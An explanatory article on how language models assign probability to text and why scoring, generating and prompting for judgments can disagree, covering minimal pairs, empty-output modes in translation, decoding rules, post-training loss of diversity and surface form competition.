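# Disagreement between what language models score as likely and what they generate or assert

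## How a language model assigns probability to text and how it is questioned

A language model, the kind of program that chat assistants run on, takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To find out what a model has learned about English grammar, for example, researchers can compute the probability it gives to a sentence, let it write sentences of its own, or ask it whether a sentence is correct. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) calls such a procedure a readout. Different readouts of the same model often conflict. A model may give a correct sentence a higher probability than a faulty one and still pick the faulty one when a prompt shows it both. Anyone who wants to say what the model knows, or how it tends to behave, then has to say which readout counts and why.

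### Tokens, strings and logarithms

Models read and predict text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most English words are single tokens. Words in other languages often break into smaller pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. At every position, the network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In one of their examples, the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

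The network gives no probability for a whole sentence directly. That number comes from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each taken in the context of everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The product is the string probability, which is the probability of one exact piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, work through an example with a toy model that bases each word's probability on only the previous word. For "I want English food", they multiply 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 and get 0.000031. The last factor is the probability that the sentence stops after "food". Today's models use all the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same.

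The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A text of 400 tokens with a typical probability of one in ten per token has a string probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Programs therefore store the logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities. A log-probability is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so programs can compare two strings by subtracting one log-probability from the other.

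A language model can score a text in one pass through the network, without generating anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluator appends the target text to its context, runs the network over both, looks up the log-probability of each target token given the tokens before it, and adds up these values.

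### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further on instructions with good responses, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. This later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

A base model can answer questions too, up to a point, because answers are likely continuations of questions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends in "A:". The web has many question lists in this layout, so "Charles" becomes a probable next token, and "Darwin" after it. But base training doesn't guarantee that this works for unusual questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About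 Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and would still fail the question. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) avoids using such questions as a main point of comparison because smaller models without instruction training may be unable to answer questions at all.

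Scoring has no such requirement and works on both kinds of model. With a post-trained model, though, the score usually depends on a conversational frame. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) scores a sentence by placing it in the assistant's turn, after a system message about being a helpful assistant and a user's turn that may contain background. The score is then the probability of the sentence as a reply in that conversation.

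### The readouts on one sentence

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, a study of an earlier type of network, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) discuss the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but a program that matched verbs to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would produce "is". In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) use the opening of this sentence to contrast measuring a model's probabilities with asking the model about them.

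The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "were" a probability of 0.30, "are" 0.20 and "is" 0.08, and spreads the remaining 0.42 over all other tokens.

If the probabilities of the five shared opening words multiply to 8 × 10⁻⁹, the string ending in "are" has probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ (log-probability −20.25) and the string ending in "is" has probability 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ (log-probability −21.17). The shared opening cancels out, leaving a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favour of "are". Candidate scoring extends this procedure to any fixed list of possible answers and treats the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

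The two strings form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test. The restriction matters because a string can be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. Hu and colleagues make this exact by treating every string as the expression of some message m, worded either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and both values of g

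The probability of a string therefore depends on how often people express such a message, as well as on how rare the error is. In a good minimal pair, both strings convey the same message, so P(m) cancels out and the comparison depends on the rarity of the error. In a badly matched pair, the difference in P(m) can outweigh the effect of the error. Hu and colleagues give the example of "He went to the store herself", which may well score higher than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia. Minimal-pair benchmarks still compare the two probabilities directly. BLiMP, a large collection of English pairs, counts an item as correct when the acceptable sentence has the higher total log-probability, as *TokEval* (2026) describes.

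In free generation, the model continues the same five words. A decoding rule picks a token from the model's distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. With random sampling, about 20 of 100 continuations begin with "are", 8 with "is" and 72 with something else. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so every continuation begins with "were".

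The remaining readouts use a metalinguistic prompt, which is a request for the model to judge a piece of text. In a forced choice, the prompt includes both sentences. One of Hu and Levy's wordings is "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", followed by the two numbered sentences and a request to respond with 1 or 2. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.55 and "2" a probability of 0.35 when the "are" sentence comes first, and 0.62 and 0.30 when the "is" sentence comes first. The model gives "1" the higher probability in both orders. To guard against this bias, Pasternak runs both orders and adds the log-probabilities for each sentence. Here the total is −1.80 for "are" and −1.53 for "is", so the method selects the ungrammatical "is" sentence.

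A yes/no prompt shows the model one sentence at a time and asks whether it is good English. If a model gives "Yes" 0.80 and "No" 0.12 for the good "are" sentence, and "Yes" 0.70 and "No" 0.20 for the bad "is" sentence, it accepts both. Hu and Levy would give this half marks, since their rule requires "No" to beat "Yes" on the bad sentence. Pasternak would mark it correct, because he only asks whether the probability of "Yes" for the good sentence times that of "No" for the bad one exceeds the product for the opposite answers, and it does (0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 against 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084). The result therefore depends on the rule for turning probabilities into a verdict as well as on the readout.

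### Why the numbers can all be right

| Readout | Text in the model's context | Tokens in play | Outcome (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the pair | The five opening words | "are", "is" | "are", by 2.5 to 1 |
| Greedy generation | The five opening words | The whole vocabulary | "were" |
| Random sampling | The five opening words | The whole vocabulary | "are" 20%, "is" 8%, other 72% |
| Forced choice | A question and both sentences | "1", "2" | "is" |
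| Yes/no | A question and one sentence | "Yes", "No" | Accepts both |

The forced-choice result is a mistake about English, but every value in this table is computed correctly. The chain rule relates the probability of a string to the probabilities of that string's own tokens. It does not constrain how P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") relates to P("1" | a question that quotes both sentences), because these are probabilities of different tokens after different texts. A consistent distribution over texts can therefore contain all the values above.

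The gap between asking and measuring remains even when the question is as close as possible to the measurement. Hu and Levy consider a prompt that quotes "The keys to the cabinet" and asks what word is most likely to come next. They reason that a model that did this perfectly would give the same distribution as it gives after the phrase alone, but that nothing guarantees the match. Their standard is also open to question, because the prompt literally asks for the single most likely word, and an ideal model might therefore put all its probability on "were".

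Judgments also come from next-token distributions, and there is more than one way to collect them. Pasternak looks up the probabilities of "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", while a person using a chat assistant lets it write the answer. If the model writes out its reasons first, its answer is also conditioned on those reasons. Kraisingkorn and colleagues distinguish the probability of "YES" given the prompt from the probability of "YES" given the prompt and the model's own rationale. Omissions or distortions in the rationale can alter the second probability.

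### Three kinds of conflict

A model's scores can conflict with the text it generates, even though both come from the same distribution. In the example, the model scores "are" above "is", but greedy decoding never produces "are", and eight in a hundred samples contain the incorrect "is". Scores and generated text can differ because scoring a pair of tokens ignores every other token, and because a decoding rule has to turn probabilities into a single text.

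When a model's scores conflict with its judgments, as they do here between the pair of strings and the forced choice, the cause is harder to find. The model may be poor at grammatical agreement, or it may handle agreement well but have trouble with the question format. Its bias towards answering "1" is a problem with the format, and it would distort answers to forced-choice questions on any subject.

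Generations and judgments can also disagree with each other. This model writes "are" more than twice as often as "is", but picks "is" when given both. Some such disagreements involve no fault. A model that writes has to divide a total probability of one among all the things it could write, whereas a model that judges can accept any number of them. "Were" and "are" are both correct after "The keys to the cabinet", and a good judge would accept each with near certainty, but neither can have a probability near one as a continuation if the other is also likely. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about a question to which helium and oganesson are both right answers. A model shouldn't be expected to write the two equally often, because generation scores depend on how common an answer is as well as whether it is correct.

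### Who needs to know which readout was in use

The dispute among linguists over whether models have learned grammar is partly about readouts. Hu and colleagues trace some of it to uncertainty about how to test for grammatical knowledge. Benchmark designers also have to choose a readout for every task, and *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) presents the same benchmarks in free-text form, in multiple-choice form, and in a form that scores only the correct answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators usually score base models by log-probability and check the written answers of post-trained ones, so a comparison between the two may change the readout along with the model. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services hide log-probabilities, so evaluators sometimes have no choice of readout.

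*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. The paper measures this prior by giving the model a scenario with two possible actions and recording which one it selects. Because someone else wrote both actions, experiments are needed to establish how well the model's choice predicts the behaviour it would produce itself.

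## Why the most probable text is not what a model usually writes

In the invented example, the most probable word after "The keys to the cabinet" was "were", yet 70 of every 100 random samples continued with something else. A token with a probability of 0.30 still turns up often, but the most probable complete reply may be one that random sampling almost never produces. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, considers a model whose top word has probability 0.45 at every step. A sampler picks the top word seven times in a row about once in 268 attempts, and ten times in a row about once in 2,900. (The paper's own figures, one in 400 and one in 5,900, fit a probability of 0.42 instead.)

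### The mode and the typical set

The mode of a distribution over texts is the single most probable complete text. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) illustrates how unrepresentative a mode can be with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 100 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰ (about 6.5 × 10⁻²³). Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, with a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰ (about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰). But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97%. Someone who tosses this coin 100 times will therefore usually get about 60 heads and almost certainly won't get all heads.

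Entropy makes this precise. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy H of a distribution is the average surprisal of its outcomes:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x), summed over all outcomes x

Natural logarithms give surprisal and entropy in nats. One toss of this coin has an entropy of 0.673 nats, and 100 tosses have 67.3. The typical set contains every sequence whose surprisal is within a chosen margin of the entropy. A margin of 4.1 nats gives exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of only 51.1 nats, so it is far outside the set because it is too probable.

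A long text sampled from a language model usually has a surprisal near the model's entropy. A text with much lower surprisal is as unusual as model output as one with much higher surprisal.

### How an empty reply becomes the mode

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good replies, many of which differ only in wording. A model divides a probability of 0.99 equally among them and gives the remaining 0.01 to an empty reply. Each good reply then has a probability of 0.00099, so the empty reply is about ten times as probable as any of them. A search for the most probable reply therefore returns the empty one, while random sampling returns a good reply 99% of the time.

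A bad output with probability ε becomes the mode, the single most probable output, when the remaining probability is split equally among more than (1 − ε)/ε good replies. That threshold is 99 replies when ε is 0.01, and just under a million when ε is one in a million. Twenty independent choices between two wordings are enough to pass the second threshold, since they give 1,048,576 versions of a reply. The more good replies a task allows, the less probable a bad output can be and still be the mode.

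### Empty translations and the argument over them

Translation researchers ran into this problem before chat assistants were common. Their systems used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. A wider beam gets closer to the most probable translation, but several groups noticed that very wide beams made translations shorter and worse.

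In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the mode, the translation the model scores as most probable, for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. They took the beam-search result as the first score to beat and searched the remaining possibilities. Adding a token to a text can only lower its log-probability, so they could abandon any partial translation that already scored below a complete one. The mode was the empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those with more than 40 tokens.

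Beam search with ten candidates failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept its translations usable. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models had a serious fault, a bias towards short outputs. However, the most probable translations of the right length were good. When exact search was restricted to translations of the same length as the human one, on about half of the test set, it scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0).

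Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the practice of searching for the mode, which translation researchers call MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding. They drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. On sentences held out from the training data, an empty translation appeared among the samples for only 7% to 29% of inputs, depending on the languages, and for those inputs it appeared 1.2 times on average. For Nepali and Sinhala texts unlike the training data, the beam-search translation was also rare, appearing among the samples for fewer than one input in ten. The samples were fairly similar to human translations in length and word statistics, while beam-search outputs differed in both. They argued that a bad mode is therefore weak evidence of how well a model has learned its distribution.

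A typical sample isn't necessarily a good translation. On METEOR, another overlap measure, single samples averaged 22.4 across the test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz prefer minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and selects the one most similar on average to the others. It doesn't select an empty translation, because that resembles nothing else in the set. With 30 samples, this method averaged 28.8, although beam search still scored higher between English and German. They also note that seeking the most probable translation is a special case of this method in which every output except an exact match counts as worthless, though few people would judge translations that way.

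Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, offer a third explanation. If a small fraction of the training data consists of the same few bad outputs, a model that learns the data perfectly will have a bad mode, or most probable output, because the good outputs share the remaining probability among many wordings. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and ten bad ones. To keep a bad abstract from being the most probable, the ten together must have a probability below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Bad outputs are far more common than that in real data. In Europarl, a collection of parliamentary texts widely used to train translation systems, Yoshida found that 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs had an empty English side. At that rate, the most probable translation of a sentence with more than about eight two-way choices of wording is empty.

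One objection is that Stahlberg and Byrne's models never saw an empty translation in training, as Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) point out in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*. Yoshida replies that Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as a full German clause paired with the single word "And". A model that learns from these that a translation may stop anywhere will assign some probability to stopping immediately. He concedes that this is, strictly speaking, an error by the model, but considers it an understandable generalization.

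Kulikov and colleagues studied where bad modes come from, using an artificial language with about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to enumerate. They compared the most probable sequences in the true distribution, the training sample, the trained model and the decoder's output. Top sequences could be lost at each stage, and how many the decoder recovered depended on the earlier stages. Bad modes therefore probably don't come from the model or the search alone.

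### Modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues made exact search for the most probable output efficient enough for models with seven billion parameters. They ran it on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a base model, and with Alpaca and Guanaco, two post-trained versions of it. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Both post-trained models had learned from examples that always contained a full response.

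The pattern across prompts supports this explanation. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single correct answer, while for open-ended requests the most probable output tended to be empty. In a Chinese–English translation model, the most probable output was empty more often for longer inputs, even though the probability of an empty output fell with length, because the number of possible translations grew faster than that probability fell.

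LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a piece of it. Copied text, like an empty output, can be relatively probable because it leaves few choices open. A loop of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.006, whereas 100 tokens of ordinary text with a probability of 0.1 each have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yoshida reviews earlier evidence of the same effect. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that beam search with GPT-2 produced repetitive text, and that human writing had a much lower and more variable probability per token. Zhang and colleagues found that human ratings of GPT-2's samples rose with probability up to a point and then fell.

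To find probable outputs that weren't empty, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable output overall was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91 (about 1 in 2,700). Its most probable twelve-token output, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," had a log-probability of −9.60 (about 1 in 15,000). The most probable output of a given length was almost always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence, but exact search was too slow beyond twelve tokens.

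For LLaMA, a quality classifier steered an approximate search away from bad outputs. Human raters preferred the results of this search 55% of the time and those of plain beam search 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the classifier was trained using a model of human preferences, so it favored quality in general as well as the absence of degenerate text.

The mode can even be better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues describe a source of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. The average sample contains ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 contains none, yet the most probable story has none. Mode-seeking can return a bad output that recurs exactly, even if such outputs are rare, while sampling is prone to small errors that vary from one text to the next. The quality of the mode therefore doesn't reliably indicate the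 quality of a sample, or vice versa.

### Decoding rules

Systems rarely sample from a model's unaltered distribution because it has a long tail of implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that this tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token reply would then contain about 15 tail tokens, and each would become part of the context for everything after it. Decoding rules deal with this in different ways.

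Greedy decoding avoids the tail by always picking the most probable token. Temperature sampling still picks at random, but first raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature T of 0.5, a ratio of 3 to 1 between two tokens becomes 9 to 1, and at temperatures above 1 the ratio moves closer to 1 to 1. Temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability and never reduces a probability to zero.

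Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Because k is fixed, nearly all of the k tokens may be implausible after "The capital of France is", while the same k may exclude many good continuations at the start of a story. Top-p sampling adapts to the context by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which is usually between 0.9 and 0.95. Both rules preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Typical sampling, a less common rule, applies the idea of the typical set to single tokens. It keeps tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy of the current distribution, so it can exclude the most probable token.

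A small invented tree shows how far these rules can diverge. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten continuations follow A, each with probability 0.1. After B, the continuation X has probability 0.9, and 100 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each text that starts with A has probability 0.06, while BX has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and is the mode.

| Rule | Texts that start with A | Texts that are BX, the mode |
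|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 60% | 36% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Beam search, two candidates | 0% | 100% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 at each token | 69% | 31% |
| Sharpening whole texts to the same degree | 22% | 78% |

Greedy decoding starts with A because A is the more probable first token, and it ends with a text one-sixth as probable as the mode, BX. Beam search with two candidates keeps both A and B after the first step, so it can go on to score BX. In a tree this small, it always finds the mode. In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, even beam search with 100 candidates missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

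### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Lowering the temperature can make a model generate its most probable text less often. In this tree, a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, which raises the share of A from 60% to 69%. X is almost certain after B, but the model chooses B less often, so the probability of BX, the most probable text, falls from 0.36 to 0.31.

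Sharpening whole texts would mean squaring the probability of every complete text and then rescaling. The ten texts that start with A would each get a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 in total, and BX would get 0.36² = 0.1296. BX would then account for 78% of the output. Token-level temperature gives a different result because it sharpens the choice between A and B before A's probability is split among ten texts. Sharpening whole texts squares those ten small probabilities separately, which leaves A with much less total weight than squaring their sum would.

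As the temperature approaches zero, token-level sampling becomes greedy decoding and always starts with A, while sharpening the distribution over whole texts always produces BX. Ordinary generation cannot sharpen whole texts, because that would require computing the probabilities of all continuations before choosing the first token. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the most probable text less frequent, so low-temperature sampling is a poor way to look for it.

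### Scored pairs that never appear

Truncation rules increase the disagreement between scores and generated text. Suppose "The keys to the cabinet" comes at the end of a story in the past tense, and the model now gives "were" a probability of 0.92, "are" 0.03 and "is" 0.01. "Are" still scores three times as likely as "is". But top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "were", because that token reaches the threshold by itself. "Are" and "is" then have zero probability of being sampled, so the preference between them can't be detected from any number of samples.

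The score still correctly describes the model's distribution, but top-p sampling produces text from a different one. A researcher can use the 3-to-1 ratio to test whether the model distinguishes singular from plural, but not to predict what a system with these settings will write, because it will write neither word. Likewise, if the two candidates were a harmful and a harmless action, the score could clearly favour one while the system always took a third.

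The value of p determines where this happens. At p = 0.95, the rule would also keep "are", so the system would write "are" about 3% of the time but still never write "is". An evaluation and a product that use the same model with different values of p can therefore differ in which outputs are possible.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

The difference between a model's most probable text and what it usually writes depends on how widely the model spreads its probability, and post-training usually concentrates it on fewer outputs. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 twenty times for a sonnet about natural language processing, and 18 of the replies began with the word "Upon".

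Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure concentration with a quantity they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's outputs and N is their length in tokens. The branching factor, B, is the number of equally likely options per token that would give the same uncertainty. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, sampling at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9. Post-training reduced B two- to fivefold overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of a reply, in one case from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion equally likely openings and the post-trained model about six.

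When the branching factor is near one, the choice of decoding rule has little effect on the output. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why decoding settings affect post-trained models less than base models. They also found that the branching factor in both kinds of model usually falls as a reply gets longer, so an answer at the end of a long chain of reasoning tends to vary less than one given immediately.

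Other researchers have measured the narrowing at successive stages of training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.175 nats per token for the base model Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on example responses lowered this to 1.055, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it to 0.776. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can reduce entropy much further. In *DeReason* (2026), the entropy of a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning fell from about 2.0 to below 0.10, mostly in the first 20 steps. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of a reply's first token fell steadily while the replies became more alike in meaning and style.

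In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether whole replies become more alike in content, which low entropy per token doesn't show. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. They generated 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the replies were in meaning. The standard post-trained model kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and a version that reasons before answering kept 38%. The effective number of distinct replies among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

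Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 trained from the base model with only reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity. This doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse in *DeReason*, because the two results measure different things and many of Karouzos and colleagues' tasks were unlike anything the training had rewarded. On story writing, for example, these versions kept almost all of the base model's variety and wrote stories no better than the base model's. Reinforcement learning may narrow a model mainly on the kinds of task it rewards.

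Diversity depends more on what the model learns from than on the order of the training stages. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its diversity during fine-tuning on examples from two other models, then regained a little during reinforcement learning. The standard version lost diversity at every stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also found that diversity fell after fine-tuning, again after preference training, and again after reinforcement learning, on both of its prompt sets.

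Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A lower temperature would be expected to make wording more uniform as well, so post-training does not simply act like one. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, to match the others, instead of the 1.0 its developers recommend.

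Base models can also produce narrow distributions in the right context. When Yang and colleagues gave a base model the first few words of an assistant-style reply, its branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model toward predictable replies that the base model could already produce. If they are right, the spread of a base model's outputs depends heavily on the prompt, and a score taken after a bare question describes a very different distribution of replies from one taken after the opening "Sure".

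## When one meaning can be worded in many ways

Many of the texts a model could write in reply to a question give the same answer in different words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are separate strings, and a language model gives each its own probability. Someone who wants to know how likely the model is to answer correctly needs the probability of the meaning, which is a sum over wordings:

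P(meaning | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every string s with that meaning

Here x is the prompt. (Even a single wording can break into tokens in several ways, so its own probability is strictly a sum too.)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.30, split evenly among six wordings, and gives a wrong answer with only one wording a probability of 0.10. Other replies share the remaining 0.60. Candidate scoring with one wording per answer compares 0.05 with 0.10 and picks the wrong answer. Random sampling produces the correct answer about 30 times in 100 and the wrong one about 10 times, so grouping the samples by meaning favours the correct answer three to one.

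### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave its name to this splitting of probability among wordings. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave very little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". The paper also describes asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the most populous nation in North America. The model scored "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

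Their correction, domain conditional pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | d) ]

Here y is the answer and d is a short text that sets up the kind of task without the question. For the prompt "The bar closed because", d is "because". A rare phrase has a low probability after both the prompt and d, so its rarity largely cancels out.

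The correction can have a similar effect to adding up the wordings, without computing the sum. The probability of a string is the probability of its meaning times the share of that probability that goes to this wording. If the share is the same after x and after d, it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. In the invented example, suppose that d alone gives the correct meaning 0.06, or 0.01 per wording, and the wrong answer 0.05. The ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 for each correct wording and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for the wrong answer, so the right answer scores higher after the correction.

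The cancellation leaves only the rise in a meaning's probability, which can rank answers differently from the probability itself. If d gave the wrong answer a probability of only 0.01, that answer's ratio would be 10 and it would win, even though the model is still three times as likely to give the right answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe this as a new competition, among questions instead of wordings, in which an answer that fits many questions gets an unfairly low score.

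Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Their correction was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, also a set of science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which raw probability favours.

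To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed the items in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is then the same for every answer, so wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but both versions gave about −12 when reversed.

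They concluded that competition was the main reason raw probability did worse than their correction. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Reversing the items raised raw accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for the correction on the original items. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. Less natural phrasing in the reversed items may have hidden part of the benefit, but the correction may also help for reasons unrelated to competition.

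### When competition can change the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues set out to measure competition directly. They define the probability lost to it as

L = Σ [ P(all wordings of a | x) − P(a | x) ], summed over the options a

In the invented example, the correct answer loses 0.25 and the wrong one loses nothing. Computing L normally requires a complete list of synonyms, which nobody has. But if M is the total probability of the options exactly as written, L can't be larger than 1 − M. Competition therefore can't change which option wins when

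1 − M < P(top option | x) − P(second option | x)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other text. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total with "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55. The invented example fails the test because 0.85 of the probability lies outside the two options, far more than the 0.05 gap between them. Failing the test doesn't prove that competition changed the result, because the outside probability may belong to unrelated text.

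They applied the test to six models from 2020 to 2022 and three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained only the question, the condition usually held for fewer than 5% of items, and never for more than 20%. When the prompt listed lettered options, gave one solved example and asked for a letter, it held for 55% to 100% of items.

Moving probability onto the options did not always raise accuracy. Between those two formats, each with one solved example, the options' average share of the probability on a set of commonsense questions rose from 1.7% to 98.7% for GPT-3 curie, a base model, but its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 19.6%, about what guessing would give. For the post-trained text-davinci-003, the options' share on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 4.9% to 99.9%, and accuracy rose from 47.5% to 65.3%.

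These results show that a high total probability for the options does not guarantee that the model divides it sensibly among them. They don't show that competition is harmless, because the lettered format also changes the task. A model that connects questions with answers well may be poor at connecting answers with letters.

The effect of the mutual-information correction also depended on the prompt format. Without solved examples, the correction raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 44.9% to 50.7% when the prompt omitted the answer options, but lowered it from 63.8% to 54.0% when the prompt listed them with letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommended omitting the options and applying the correction for base models, and listing lettered options without the correction for post-trained models.

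### Adding up paraphrases

Current models can easily write paraphrases, so evaluators can now score several wordings of each option. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English documents and another on Spanish translations of the same documents, so both sets should have learned roughly the same facts. At one billion parameters, the English model scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy and the Spanish model scored 70.0% on its Spanish translation. When the researchers scored up to six wordings of every option and kept the highest score for each, the English model got 70.5% and the Spanish model 70.2%. Two English models, one of them trained on text that had been translated into Spanish and back, started with a gap of the same size, and the same method reduced it to 0.1 points.

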